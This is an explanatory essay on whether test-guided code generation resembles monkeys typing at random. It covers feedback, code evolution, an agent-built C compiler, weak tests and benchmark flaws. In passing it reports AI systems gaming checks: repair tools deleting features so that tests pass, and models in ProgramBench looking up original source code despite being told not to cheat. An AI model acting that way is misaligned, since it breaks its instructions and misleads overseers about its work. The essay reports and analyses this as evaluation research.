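Neither side disputes that ordinary reinforcement learning needs some successes to start from. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) explains that when every sample fails on a problem, there is no successful attempt to reinforce. Training a model to gain an ability it lacks therefore requires some other guidance at first.

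*RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) used partial credit to train a model. The tasks come from a 2010 computer game about machines that sort robots by the coloured patterns they carry. Sun and colleagues invented a programming language for the game, so no model could have seen the solutions before. On one family of these tasks, a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters solved none of the 100 test problems in 128 attempts at each. It learned nothing from training that rewarded only programs that passed every test. Sun and colleagues then rewarded it for the share of tests each program passed. This produced a few complete successes, and they switched back to all-or-nothing rewards. For about 450 steps, fewer than 1% of the model's programs passed every test. Then the rate rose abruptly, and the trained model eventually solved the whole family.

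The original model's 12,800 failures only put its average success rate below about one in 4,000, so it may have been able to solve some of these problems. But a rise from there to nearly 100% amounts to at least 12 bits, compared with about 1.5 in the experiment by Yue and colleagues, so for practical purposes the model had gained a new ability.

The sceptic is right that this success required search. The model made 768 attempts per step, or about 350,000 over the 450 steps before the breakthrough. A random typist would not improve after that many attempts, whereas the trained model also solved test problems that were not part of its training.

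Even if Yue and colleagues are right that reinforcement learning mostly makes existing successes more frequent, the original model is still very different from a random typist. They note that choosing tokens uniformly at random would also reach a correct solution eventually, but only after an astronomical number of attempts, whereas the original model needs between 128 and 1,024. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a uniform generator needs about 100,000 attempts on average (16.6 bits) to produce one particular token, which is more than the original model's entire 1,024 attempts (10 bits).

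## What changes when attempts learn from earlier ones

The random typist and the repeatedly sampled language model both start afresh on every attempt. Most programming instead involves running a draft, looking at what went wrong and changing it. The monkey argument leaves out this revision because it gives every attempt the same chance p of success, whatever happened before.

Without that assumption, the chance that the first n attempts all fail is

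(1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

where pᵢ is the chance that attempt i succeeds, given the results of all the attempts before it. For the typist, every pᵢ is the same. If a generator makes good use of feedback, pᵢ rises, and its success rate on the first attempt is a poor guide to how many attempts it will need.

Feedback can also make things worse. Suppose each failure leads a generator further down a wrong path, so that its chance of success is 1/4 on the first attempt, 1/8 on the second, and halves with each attempt after that. These chances add up to 1/2, so the generator probably has no better than an even chance of ever succeeding, however long it runs. A typist with a one-in-a-trillion chance per attempt eventually succeeds with probability 1. Premise 1 of the monkey argument, that enough attempts always produce a pass, is therefore a theorem about typists but can be false for a system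 that learns from its attempts.

### The weasel phrase

In *The Blind Watchmaker* (1986), the biologist Richard Dawkins used a typing monkey to explain the power of accumulated small changes. The monkey has to type a line from *Hamlet*, METHINKS IT IS LIKE A WEASEL, on a keyboard with 26 capital letters and a space bar. The line has 28 characters, so there are 27^28 (about 10^40) possible texts, or 133 bits.

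Now suppose that the oracle judges each character separately. A typist who never repeats a wrong guess for a character can find it in at most 27 guesses, then move on to the next. The guesses for each character add up instead of multiplying, so the whole line takes at most 27 × 28 = 756 guesses, and 392 on average.

The typist can find the target even if the oracle gives only the number of correct characters. The typist starts from any 28-character text and changes one character at a time. If the number goes up, the new character is right, and if it goes down, the old one was. This takes at most 729 complete texts.

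Dawkins's own program made many copies of a random text, each with a few random errors, kept the copy that most resembled the target, and repeated the process with that copy. In one run it reached the target in 43 generations, and a version written in Pascal took 11 seconds.

Dawkins's program works because it compares every copy with the finished line. Dawkins acknowledged that this makes it a misleading picture of evolution, which has no distant target. It would also misrepresent programming, since anyone who could mark each character of a draft as right or wrong would already have the finished program. A test suite checks only what a program does. Whether that helps a search depends on whether programs with nearly correct code also behave nearly correctly.

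### How much a test run reveals

A pass/fail result has two possible values, so it provides at most one bit of information. If the oracle returns the number of tests passed out of m, there are m + 1 possible results, which provide at most log₂(m + 1) bits. For seven tests, about the average in HumanEval, the maximum is 3 bits. A list of which tests passed can provide up to m bits, and an error message that includes the program's actual output can provide more.

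These limits apply to any search that starts with no knowledge of the answer. The weasel line takes 133 bits to specify, and a pass/fail oracle gives at most one bit per run, so a search using one needs at least 133 runs to guarantee finding the line. A count of correct characters has 29 possible values and gives at most 4.9 bits per run, which lowers the minimum to 28 runs.

A real search usually gets far less than the maximum, because a result is informative only if it was hard to predict. When an attempt passes with probability p, a pass/fail result provides on average

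p log₂(1/p) + (1 − p) log₂(1/(1 − p))

bits. This equals one bit when p is 1/2. When p is one in a million, it is about 0.00002 bits, so a generator would need some 47,000 runs to gather a single bit.

Partial scores can also mislead a search. Suppose the task is to write a function that checks whether a whole number n is even, and half the test inputs are even. The correct program is `n%2==0`. The program `n%2==1` is one character away from it but fails every test, while `True`, which ignores the input, passes half of them. A search that keeps the higher-scoring candidate will discard `n%2==1`, the better starting point. STOKE, the search for fast machine code, got stuck in a similar way on the program that always returned zero. A programmer who saw the outputs as well as the score would notice that `n%2==1` always gives the opposite of the right answer. A language model can also use the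 outputs this way, which is a large part of how it differs from a search guided only by a score.

### Plain sampling against code evolution

Since 2025, several AI systems have combined language models with the kind of selection in Dawkins's program. In code evolution, a model receives earlier programs with their scores and writes new versions. The system then chooses which programs to develop further, usually favouring a mixture of high scores and variety. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve improved several mathematical bounds this way. Sakana AI's ShinkaEvolve is a similar system whose code is public.

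Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, asked how much the elaborate search contributes. They compared ShinkaEvolve with two much simpler methods:

- Independent sampling gives a model the same prompt again and again and keeps the best program.
- Sequential sampling generates 20 programs, picks three at random from those that ran without errors, and adds them and their scores to the prompt for the next 20. After ten rounds it starts again from scratch.

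Sequential sampling uses feedback, but it doesn't favour high-scoring programs when it picks the three.

The main comparison used nine mathematical problems from the AlphaEvolve paper and gave each method a budget of $20 per problem. In one problem, the program must fit 26 circles into a square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. An oracle can easily add up the radii and check that no circles overlap. Independent sampling beat ShinkaEvolve on two of the nine problems and tied with it on two. Sequential sampling beat it on four and tied on two. The table shows four of the problems.

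| Problem | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Independent sampling | Sequential sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of radii of 26 circles in a square (higher is better) | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |
| Spheres touching a central one in 11 dimensions (higher is better) | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |
| Smallest triangle formed by 11 points (higher is better) | 0.0365 | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 |
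| Bound in an uncertainty inequality (lower is better) | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |

AlphaEvolve's results are not directly comparable with those of the three $20 methods, because AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget and more expert guidance. On the sphere problem, all three methods fell far short of the 592 that mathematicians had reached before AlphaEvolve.

The name of the paper's first baseline, "IID random sampling", could mislead a reader who has the typing monkey in mind, because both baselines draw their programs from Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of Google's strongest models at the time. Someone typing at random would have to search more than 2^500 possibilities to set the 78 numbers that describe a circle packing, even to only two decimal places. The result casts doubt on the value of elaborate search around a model, but not on the value of the model itself, which all three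 methods relied on.

Feedback made a modest difference on these problems. Sequential sampling did better than independent sampling on four, worse on two and equally well on three. The comparison with ShinkaEvolve is rough, because the cost allowed only one ShinkaEvolve run per problem. But Gideoni and Risi both have ties to Sakana AI, and they adjusted some of ShinkaEvolve's settings in its favour, so they had no obvious reason to understate its performance.

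How people formulated a problem mattered more than the search method. For the uncertainty inequality, the program chooses the coefficients of a formula, and the original version allowed only the first four to be nonzero. All the searches, including AlphaEvolve's, lowered the known bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then allowed eight coefficients and rescaled the formula to avoid numerical errors. With the same $20 budget, both baselines and ShinkaEvolve reached 0.3482. The new formulation, which a person had to devise, improved the bound by about 20 times as much as the searches had within the old one.

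The prompt also affected the results. ShinkaEvolve's usual prompt for the circle problem contains expert hints, such as placing circles of different sizes at the corners and edges. It reached its best known result in all three runs with these hints, but in only one of three with a plain prompt. The same hints made both baselines worse. If only one system gets expert hints, a comparison may therefore measure the effect of the hints.

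Both baselines, independent and sequential sampling, beat ShinkaEvolve on eight of ten optimisation problems when each method was given 50 programs per problem. On ten machine-learning contests, programs that Gemini wrote in one go almost never ran without errors, so Gideoni and colleagues let both baselines debug each program until it ran. Sequential sampling then beat AIDE, a system designed for such contests, on six of the ten, and independent sampling beat it on two. On these contests, the baselines needed error messages but not an elaborate selection procedure.

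The last experiment searched for scaffolds, programs that call a language model several times to answer one question. Each method tried dozens of scaffolds on 30 AIME problems, ran each scaffold three times and kept the best. The chosen scaffolds' accuracy then fell by more than ten percentage points on the following year's problems, while the accuracy of a simple majority vote fell by only about five. The chosen scaffolds also scored lower on the original problems when Gideoni and colleagues ran them ten times. All the chosen scaffolds did worse than the majority vote. The searches had mostly selected scaffolds that had been lucky, and any search guided by a noisy score can use all its attempts following random variation.

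### A C compiler built against tests

Software projects can provide much richer feedback than a single score. A well-documented example is Anthropic's C compiler, the project that prompted Derek Jones's question about monkeys on keyboards. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Nicholas Carlini, 2026) describes how 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote it over two weeks without internet access.

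Each copy chose a task, reserved it by writing a small text file, changed the code, merged its changes with the other copies' and stopped. A new session then began with no memory of the last one, so the agents kept notes on their progress and on failed approaches. Nearly 2,000 sessions cost just under $20,000 and produced about 100,000 lines of Rust code. Each session started from the code that earlier ones had left, whereas 2,000 independent attempts at a whole compiler would have been worth 11 bits.

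Carlini reports that the instructions specified some aspects of the design but not how to achieve them, contrary to Jones's guess about detailed specifications. Most of the human effort went into the tests and how they presented results. The tests printed only a few lines, put the reason for each error on the same line as the word ERROR, and had a fast mode that ran a 1% or 10% sample. When new features began to break old ones, Carlini added stricter checks on every change.

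At first the agents could easily share the work because the compiler test suites contained hundreds of separate tests, and each agent could pick a different failing one. They got stuck on the Linux kernel, which was a single test that either passed or failed, so all 16 agents ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's fixes.

Carlini used GCC, an established compiler, as a reference. A new test compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC and the rest, chosen at random, with Claude's compiler. If the kernel worked, the files compiled with Claude's compiler were fine. If it failed, the agents could recompile some of those files with GCC and test again to narrow down the fault. If one file out of 1,024 is at fault and each test halves the suspects, ten tests will find it. A random typist learns almost nothing from a pass/fail result, but here each result could provide close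 to a full bit of information, because the test was designed to make either outcome likely. Some faults appeared only when two particular files were compiled together, and finding those required another method.

The finished compiler can build a working Linux kernel for three families of processor, and passes 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites. Carlini also lists its shortcomings:

- It relies on GCC for a small part of the kernel needed to start up on Intel-type processors. Its own version of that part came to over 60 kilobytes, and Linux allows 32.
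- Its assembler and linker, which turn the compiler's output into a finished program, still had bugs, so a demonstration used GCC's.
- With all its optimisations switched on, it produces slower programs than GCC does with all of them switched off.
- Attempts to fix several of these problems often broke something else.

Carlini had given earlier Claude models the same project. Models before Opus 4.5 could barely produce a working compiler. Opus 4.5 produced one that passed large test suites but couldn't compile any large real-world project. Good tests were therefore not enough without a sufficiently capable model.

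Independent reviewers disagree about how closely the compiler was fitted to its tests. In *The Claude C Compiler* (2026), Chris Lattner, who created the Clang compiler, calls it a competent textbook implementation of the kind a strong team of undergraduates might build. He sees nothing new in it and thinks Claude in effect translated large parts of GCC and the compiler framework LLVM, whose code was in its training data. Several design choices seem to him to be aimed at passing the tests, and he expects the compiler to do poorly on anything else.

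John Regehr's (2026) research group makes tools that test compilers with randomly generated programs. In earlier tests with two of these tools, Claude's compiler had silently produced wrong code for 14 of 101 programs from one and 5 of 101 from the other. Regehr gave short examples of such failures to OpenAI's coding agent Codex, with GCC and LLVM as references and no other guidance. After 11 fixes, about 200,000 new programs from each tool revealed no more errors. Lattner's expectation was therefore too pessimistic for the part of C that these tools cover. Regehr notes that a small set of fixes would not have been enough if the compiler's design had been too specialised for its original tests. He still doesn't consider the compiler even a useful prototype by professional standards.

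The reviewers found the weakest points where the agents had no test to guide them. Jones reports in Shape of Code that the compiler accepts many programs it should reject, and that its code for a standard optimisation has no effect on its output. Regehr (2026) suggests in *Zero-Degree-of-Freedom LLM Coding using Executable Oracles* that the agents would have produced faster code if a test had counted the instructions the code executed, but calls this speculation.

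Regehr also describes a case that comes closer to separating what the feedback contributed from what the model did. The task was to write the routines a compiler uses to work out facts about a value in advance, such as which of its binary digits are certain to be zero. A routine must never be wrong, and it should establish as much as possible. Codex was fairly good at this on its own. With one tool that checked for errors and another that measured how much each routine established, it produced better routines than Regehr had seen in any real compiler or from the group's own random search, which used no language model. Each tool also made the other harder to game, since a routine that establishes nothing passes the error check but scores poorly on the other measure. Regehr gives no figures, so this is only an expert's impression, but it suggests that the model and the feedback both mattered.

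### Months of work or many short jobs

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argues in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (April 2026) that AI systems can often complete software engineering (SWE) tasks that would take a person months, if the results are easy and cheap to check. Greenblatt measures this by time horizon, which is how long a person would need for tasks on which an AI has a 50% success rate. For easily checked software tasks that need no new ideas, Greenblatt tentatively put the horizon of the best public models in March 2026 at somewhere between a month and several years. That is about 20 times as long as their horizon on the more varied tasks used by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. The horizon for a 90% success rate would be much shorter.

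Part of the evidence comes from Greenblatt's own trials. On two very large software projects, AI agents did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work, with an hour or two spent on written guidance and occasional reminders to keep going. The code quality was low. Greenblatt doesn't name the projects, so others can't check the estimate.

Greenblatt's explanation is that an AI can write a set of tests and then spend a very long time improving its program against them. It often makes poor decisions, but the tests expose many of them and it can try again. When the same setup was used to improve an AI research result that was already well optimised, it made between a few days' and a little over a week's progress. It was short of good ideas, which repeated testing couldn't supply.

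The alignment researcher Paul Christiano replied that such tasks may be long only in total. He argued that if an AI can use unlimited computation, it should be compared with an unlimited supply of people who each work on the project for a limited time. The horizon is then the shortest time per person in which such a team could finish the project.

Christiano's main example is rebuilding an existing program that comes with tests. A newcomer can pick a failing test, see what the original program does in that case, write the missing code and run the other tests to check that nothing else broke. The next newcomer does the same with another test. On this measure, the horizon for Greenblatt's projects might be a few days or a week. Christiano expects that such a team would make a huge number of mistakes in whatever the tests didn't cover, and would write code that is hard to maintain. He sees roughly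 the same pattern in programs that AI systems have rebuilt.

The history of the C compiler fits this account well. The agents made quick progress while there were hundreds of separate tests to share out, stalled when they reached the kernel, and moved forward again only after a person, Carlini, found a way to divide it.

Greenblatt broadly agreed, but replied that the estimate had always been based on a limited computing budget, between 1% and 100% of what people would cost for the same task, so the human team's budget should be limited too. Greenblatt suggested comparing an AI with a team whose members each work for a week before being replaced, with total labour capped at about 100 times what the project would normally take. Greenblatt accepted that the horizon might well be only a few days on such a measure, but said that an AI with a one-week horizon could still speed up AI research a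 great deal. AI systems may also be unusually good at divided work, because they can absorb a project's written notes very quickly.

Christiano accepted the capped budget as more realistic. The remaining question is an empirical one, how much extra labour it takes to divide a project into short jobs. Christiano suspects it takes fairly little for these tasks. Neither of them cites a trial in which people worked this way.

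This disagreement has little to do with the monkey argument. Even on Christiano's account, each worker has to understand a failing test and program competently for days. Adding random typists to the team would not help, because they can't use test results.

Later results support Greenblatt's point about budgets. In Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* (2026), a benchmark developed with METR, models must rebuild 25 existing programs without seeing the source code. Their versions must match the originals' output exactly, including on hidden tests. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt a bioinformatics toolkit of about 16,000 lines in 14 hours for $251 and passed all but one of 2,001 tests. Epoch AI estimates that the job would take an engineer 2 to 17 weeks without AI. At an assumed $100 an hour, even two weeks of work would cost $8,000, about 32 times as much.

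Opus 4.7 led the benchmark with 56% when The Decoder reported on it, but every model failed the most complex tasks. The developers, quoted in Clark (2026), estimate that the leading models of a year earlier would have scored about 30%. Some of the original programs were probably in the models' training data. However, the models succeeded on several programs they showed no sign of having memorised and failed on some they seemed to have memorised, so memorisation is unlikely to explain most of the results.

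MirrorCode does not establish how long the individual steps are. Every task in it is to rebuild an existing program, the kind of work Christiano expects to divide most easily.

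## When passing the test is not doing the task

Premise 3 of the monkey argument is that a candidate that passes the test does the task. Whether this is true depends on the generator as well as the test. Passing the same tests can be good evidence that a program is correct if a capable model wrote it, but almost no evidence if a random typist did.

### How many accepted programs are correct

Suppose that a generator writes a correct program with probability p. The oracle accepts every correct program, and it accepts a wrong program from this generator with probability f. Out of n candidates, about np are correct and pass. Of the other n(1 − p), a fraction f also pass. The share of accepted programs that are correct is therefore

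p / (p + (1 − p)f)

If a model writes a correct program with probability p = 0.3 and the test accepts a wrong one with probability f = 0.02, then out of 1,000 candidates the test accepts, on average, 300 correct programs and 14 wrong ones. About 96% of the accepted programs are therefore correct.

Suppose a blind enumerator has p = 10^−9 and f = 10^−6. The test is much better at rejecting this generator's wrong programs, because most of them are gibberish. But out of a billion candidates, the test accepts one correct program and about a thousand wrong ones, so only about 0.1% of the accepted programs are correct. With ten million attempts per task, the enumerator would get a nearly perfect score on a benchmark that counted only passes, and it would return a correct program on only about one task in a thousand.

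When correct programs are rare, most accepted programs are correct only if f, the chance that a wrong candidate passes the test, is smaller than p, the chance that a candidate is correct. A typist choosing characters uniformly at random has about a 1 in 2^85 chance of producing a particular 13-character program, so the test would have to pass fewer than one in 2^85 wrong candidates.

A test can easily accept a program that doesn't do the task. Suppose the task is to check whether a whole number n above 1 is prime, and the tests use the numbers 3 to 8. The program `n%2` passes them all, because it gives 1 for odd numbers and 0 for even ones, which Python treats as equal to True and False. A typist choosing characters uniformly at random would produce this three-character program about 10^49 times as often as a correct 28-character one, `all(n%i for i in range(2,n))`. Adding 9 to the tests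 would expose the error, but other short, wrong programs might still pass.

A blind typist's first passing program will usually be one of the shortest that the test accepts. Premise 3 therefore holds for the typist only if the test rejects every wrong program shorter than the correct one. The test in Massalin's superoptimizer seems to have met this standard for the sign function, because a program had to give the right output for about 2,000 inputs.

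### More attempts don't make a pass more reliable

Sampling more does not make up for a weak test. If a generator draws candidates independently from the same distribution until one passes, the first accepted program is equally likely to be correct however many failures came before it.

Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives the exact chance of ending up with a correct program. If s = p + (1 − p)f is the chance that a candidate passes, the chance that N attempts produce a pass and that the chosen program is correct is

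(p/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

The second factor approaches 1 as N grows, but the first is the share of accepted programs that are correct, which doesn't depend on N. The model with p = 0.3 returns a correct program 30% of the time with one attempt and 93% with ten. No matter how many attempts they get, the model can't exceed 96% and the enumerator can't exceed 0.1%.

On a benchmark that mixes easy and hard tasks, extra attempts make the average pass less reliable, because a larger share of the passes comes from hard tasks. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) describes a simple model of this, with values based on Llama 3.1 8B's results on HumanEval. In the model, 58% of tasks are easy and 42% are hard. The probability that an attempt is correct, p, is 0.87 on an easy task and 0.13 on a hard one. The probability that a wrong program passes the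 test, f, is 0.25 on both. A program that passes is therefore correct 96% of the time on an easy task and 37% of the time on a hard one.

With one attempt per task, most passes are on easy tasks, and 84% of accepted programs are correct. With unlimited attempts, every hard task eventually produces a pass too, and that share falls to 72%. The generator then solves 72% of tasks instead of 56%, but it also returns wrong programs for 28% of tasks instead of 11%. If a wrong program does as much harm as a correct one does good, the best number of attempts in this example is two.

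### A ceiling for weaker models

Stroebl and colleagues also measured the effect directly using HumanEval+ and MBPP+, which add many more tests to HumanEval and to MBPP, another set of short Python tasks. They used the original tests as the oracle and counted a program as correct only if it also passed the added tests.

The models ranged from small open ones, such as Vicuna 7B, to GPT-4o. Most wrote at least 200 programs for each HumanEval+ task and 50 for each MBPP+ task. For each model, Stroebl and colleagues compared the single-attempt success rate with the share of accepted programs that were correct. That share is the highest success rate the model could reach with unlimited attempts.

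Among programs that passed the original tests, the share that were correct rose almost linearly with the model's strength. For several models, this share was below GPT-4o's success rate on a single attempt, so no number of attempts would let them match GPT-4o as long as the original tests decided which program to keep.

One of the wrong programs was supposed to return only the positive numbers in a list. It picked out the right numbers but also converted each one to a whole number. It passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers. Others failed on an empty input or ran too slowly on a large one.

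Much of the effect came from tasks with weak tests. On 70 of 150 HumanEval+ tasks, fewer than 90% of the programs that passed the original tests were correct. The ceiling therefore depends on both the model and the test, and better tests would raise it. Stroebl and colleagues didn't check whether the models had seen the original tests in training, which could have affected the results.

A second experiment gave a correct program a value of 1 and subtracted a penalty for each wrong one, but did not penalize computation. When the penalty was 4, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four of the Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models plotted. This result depends on the penalty, since more attempts never hurt when there is none.

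Iyengar measured f, the share of wrong programs that pass, and found it higher for the stronger model. On the same HumanEval programs, the original tests accepted 1.5% of Vicuna 7B's wrong programs and 31% of GPT-4o's. This doesn't contradict Stroebl and colleagues, who measured the share of passing programs that are wrong. A strong model makes few mistakes, and those it makes are often near misses that a short test doesn't catch. For illustration, if a model has p = 0.9 and f = 0.31, 97% of its passing programs are correct, compared with 88% for a model with p = 0.1 and f = 0.015.

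A uniform typist is the extreme case. Its f is tiny because almost everything it types fails to run, but its p is even smaller for any program of useful length. A low rate of wrong passes therefore doesn't show that a generator's passes are trustworthy.

### Repairs that deleted the feature

Automated program repair provides a real case similar to the enumerator's. RSRepair, which changes programs at random, needed fewer trial patches than the more elaborate GenProg, as an earlier section described. In *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) checked what the patches from RSRepair, GenProg and a third system, AE, did. (The first author is not the Qi who developed RSRepair.) They also built Kali, a very simple system that can only remove functionality, by deleting code, forcing a condition to be always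 true or always false, or making a function return early.

| System | Bugs attempted | Reported as fixed | Gave correct outputs on the test inputs | Correctly fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 105 | 55 | 18 | 2 |
| RSRepair | 24 | 24 | 10 | 2 |
| AE | 105 | 54 | 27 | 3 |
| Kali | 105 | – | 27 | 3 |

The first large drop, from 55 to 18 for GenProg, came from faulty test scripts. Some checked that the program exited without an error code but didn't check its output. The second drop came from tests that covered too little. Of the 110 GenProg patches that gave the right outputs on the test inputs, 104 amounted to deleting functionality. If a test fails because a feature crashes, and no test checks that the feature works, removing the feature makes every test pass. Some patches also introduced security holes.

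Kali is a baseline in the sense used here, and it did at least as well as the systems it was compared with. The earlier result for random search therefore counts for much less. RSRepair found passing patches efficiently, but it correctly fixed only two of its 24 bugs.

Qi and colleagues then added tests that exposed the bad patches and ran GenProg again on those bugs, but it found no patches. Better tests removed the false positives but didn't help GenProg find correct repairs, most of which were probably outside the set of changes it could make.

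The original tests had been good enough for the projects' own programmers, whose fixes were usually correct. A programmer who understands the code has a high p, so few of the fixes that pass even a weak test are wrong. The same test is unreliable for checking the output of a search that will try anything.

### Would a maintainer accept the code?

Code can pass thorough tests and still be unusable in a real project. METR has twice compared test results with human judgement of pull requests (proposed code changes).

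METR's *Research Update* (August 2025) tested an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The agent passed the original programmers' tests, which it didn't see, 38% of the time, but METR's staff judged that none of the 15 pull requests they reviewed was ready to merge. Only four of those had passed the tests, and of these, one still lacked core functionality and all had too few tests of their own. METR estimated that these four needed 26 minutes of repair on average, compared with 1.3 hours for a person to do a whole task. The sample was tiny, and the reviewers were not the projects' maintainers.

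The second study, from March 2026, was larger. METR had four maintainers from three projects review 296 AI-written pull requests for tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 GitHub issues that experts had screened for quality. Five models from 2024 and 2025 had written the code. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. They weren't told who or what had written each change.

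The maintainers would have merged 68% of those human changes, so METR divided the AI models' merge rates by 0.68. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed the tests. On average, the models scored 24 percentage points lower in the maintainers' reviews than on the tests.

Some changes didn't fix the issue or broke other code, which makes them false positives in the strict sense. Others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. These count as failures only if the task was to produce a change that the project would accept, rather than just to fix the bug.

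METR warns against reading the result as a limit on what the models can do. The agents had one try, whereas a human programmer normally gets comments and revises the work. Better instructions might also fix many of the problems. The maintainers worked without the automatic checks they normally use and may have recognised some of the human changes. METR's narrower claim is that someone who takes a benchmark score as the share of real issues an agent can resolve may overestimate the agent's usefulness.

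These rejections do little to support the monkey argument, because even a poorly styled change that fixes the issue is far too unlikely for random typing to produce. But the rejections do show that a 60% pass rate doesn't imply a 60% merge rate.

### Tests that reject correct programs

The formula so far assumes that the oracle accepts every correct program. If it accepts only a fraction c of them, the share of accepted programs that are correct becomes

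cp / (cp + (1 − p)f)

A test that is too strict therefore lowers a generator's score and, if f stays the same, makes its passes less reliable as well.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model often failed. Engineers found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them, or about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems. In one case, the tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentioned, so a correct solution that used any other name would fail.

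METR found valid changes failing the tests much less often than OpenAI did. Its maintainers reviewed 31 changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found a valid change for only one issue. OpenAI had deliberately picked problems that a strong model kept failing, which are more likely to have bad tests.

A model can pass a strict test by using memorized information. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible to solve from their descriptions. Its written reasoning for one task included the fact that a later version of the software had added a parameter called `edit_only`, which the tests required but the description didn't explicitly ask for. A pass on such a task is evidence that the model had seen the answer, although the code may still be good.

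OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and then withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. Some tests contradict the instructions, for instance by requiring two spaces where the example shows one. Others check too little, so an incomplete solution can pass. Human reviewers named insufficient checking as the main problem in 9.4% of tasks, and an AI-assisted review did so in 4.1%.

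### Comparison with a working program

Hiding the tests stops a generator from writing code that merely returns the expected answers. It doesn't make the tests more thorough, and the ceiling on resampling still applies if the generator can keep submitting until something passes.

One way to get many more tests is to use an existing program as the reference. *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) gives an agent a compiled program and its documentation, but not its source code, and asks it to write a program that behaves the same way. The 200 tasks range from small command-line tools to the database SQLite and the video software FFmpeg. Another agent ran each original program on varied inputs and turned the results into hidden tests, with a median of 770 per task. The pipeline discarded any test that the original program failed or that a dummy program passed, so a program that does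 nothing should score zero.

At launch, none of nine models passed every test on any task. The best, Claude Opus 4.7, passed at least 95% of the tests on 3% of tasks. A week later, GPT 5.5 solved one task completely, according to Snorkel AI's *Benchtalks #2* (2026).

The tests still cover a finite number of inputs, so a copy could pass them all and differ from the original on other inputs. Yang and colleagues also warn that the share of tests passed doesn't reliably show how much of a program works, and that a single failure may point to a basic flaw.

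Comparing outputs also doesn't show how the agent produced its program. A "copy" that runs the original would match it on every input, so Yang and colleagues count this as cheating. When they gave four models internet access and told them not to cheat, a panel of AI judges flagged the three stronger ones on 20% to 36% of tasks, mostly for looking up the source code. The judges often disagreed, so these rates are rough. The main experiment allowed no internet access.

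Critics argue that some tasks can't be solved. The essay *Is ProgramBench Impossible?* cites seqtk, a tool for analysing biological sequences. The hidden tests use two seqtk commands that, according to the essay, don't appear in the documentation the agent receives, so an agent could discover them only by guessing their names. Yang and colleagues, however, say that their audit of all 200 tasks found no test of an undocumented command. The seqtk example is a good reason to doubt that finding, but not to dismiss the other 199 tasks.

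In a comment under the essay, a reader also worried that the original program fails about 10% of the listed tests for one task. This matters less, because the benchmark ignores those tests when it scores a solution. In another comment, a reader noted that nobody has reported how well people do. Without a human score, it's hard to interpret a model's score of zero.

If the critics are right, models' scores on the affected tasks understate their ability, and the flaws don't make the tasks easier for monkeys to pass. A more basic limitation is that this kind of oracle uses the original program as the specification. If that program has a bug that the tests cover, a copy must reproduce the bug to pass.

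### Proofs and wrong specifications

A proof checker can remove the uncertainty about untested inputs. The programmer or model supplies a program with a formal proof that it meets a specification, a precise statement of what the program must do. The checker then verifies each step. Amrollahi, Karimi and colleagues, in *AI Coding Benchmarks Need Proofs, Not Just Tests*, explain the advantage with a bug that affects a fraction ε of inputs. The chance that k random tests all miss it is

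(1 − ε)^k

If a bug affects one input in 10,000, a thousand random tests will miss it about 90% of the time, whereas a valid proof that the program is correct covers every input.

With a sound proof checker and the right specification, f is zero, so every accepted program is correct, however small p is. Premise 3 then holds even for a random typist, because a monkey that typed a program and a valid proof of its correctness would have done the task. The obstacle would be premise 2, since the monkey would have to type the proof as well as the program.

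A checker that gives this certainty also rejects many programs that are probably correct. Amrollahi and colleagues tested two models on 189 short programming tasks from Verina, a benchmark in the Lean proof language. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote programs that passed the tests on 75% of tasks. Within 50 attempts, it proved its program correct on 15% of tasks, and on another 60% it found neither a proof nor a counterexample. GPT-5.1 had similar results. Neither model proved any test-passing program wrong, and Amrollahi and colleagues accept that most of the undecided programs are likely correct. The experiment therefore shows how hard the proofs were for these models rather than how often the tests were wrong, and a stronger prover would settle more cases.

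A proof also establishes only what the specification states. If the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in order, the program `[]` meets it, because it always returns an empty list and an empty list is in order. A random typist would produce the two characters of `[]` about 70 trillion times as often as the nine of `sorted(a)`, so a weak specification has the same problem as a weak test. To rule out `[]`, the specification must also require the output to contain the same items as the input.

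Amrollahi and colleagues give an example from SymPy, a mathematics library. One of its functions was supposed to list the rearrangements of a sequence in which every item moves to a new position, but it accepted some that left an item in place. The project's tests missed the error. Their Lean specification catches it by requiring that every rearrangement the program accepts move every item. A program that accepts nothing would also satisfy the specification, a gap they left deliberately to isolate one known bug. They wrote this and five similar specifications from reports of known bugs, so the examples don't show that anyone would have written the right specification before the bugs were found.

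Some specifications are so loose that every program meets them, for instance because they apply only under a condition that never occurs. Others describe a simplified version of the computer. For nearly a decade, Java's standard binary search calculated the midpoint of a range as `(lo + hi) / 2`, which failed on very large arrays because the sum exceeded the largest number the variable could hold. Ordinary tests missed the bug because their arrays were too small. A proof that treated the variables as whole numbers with no upper limit would have missed it too.

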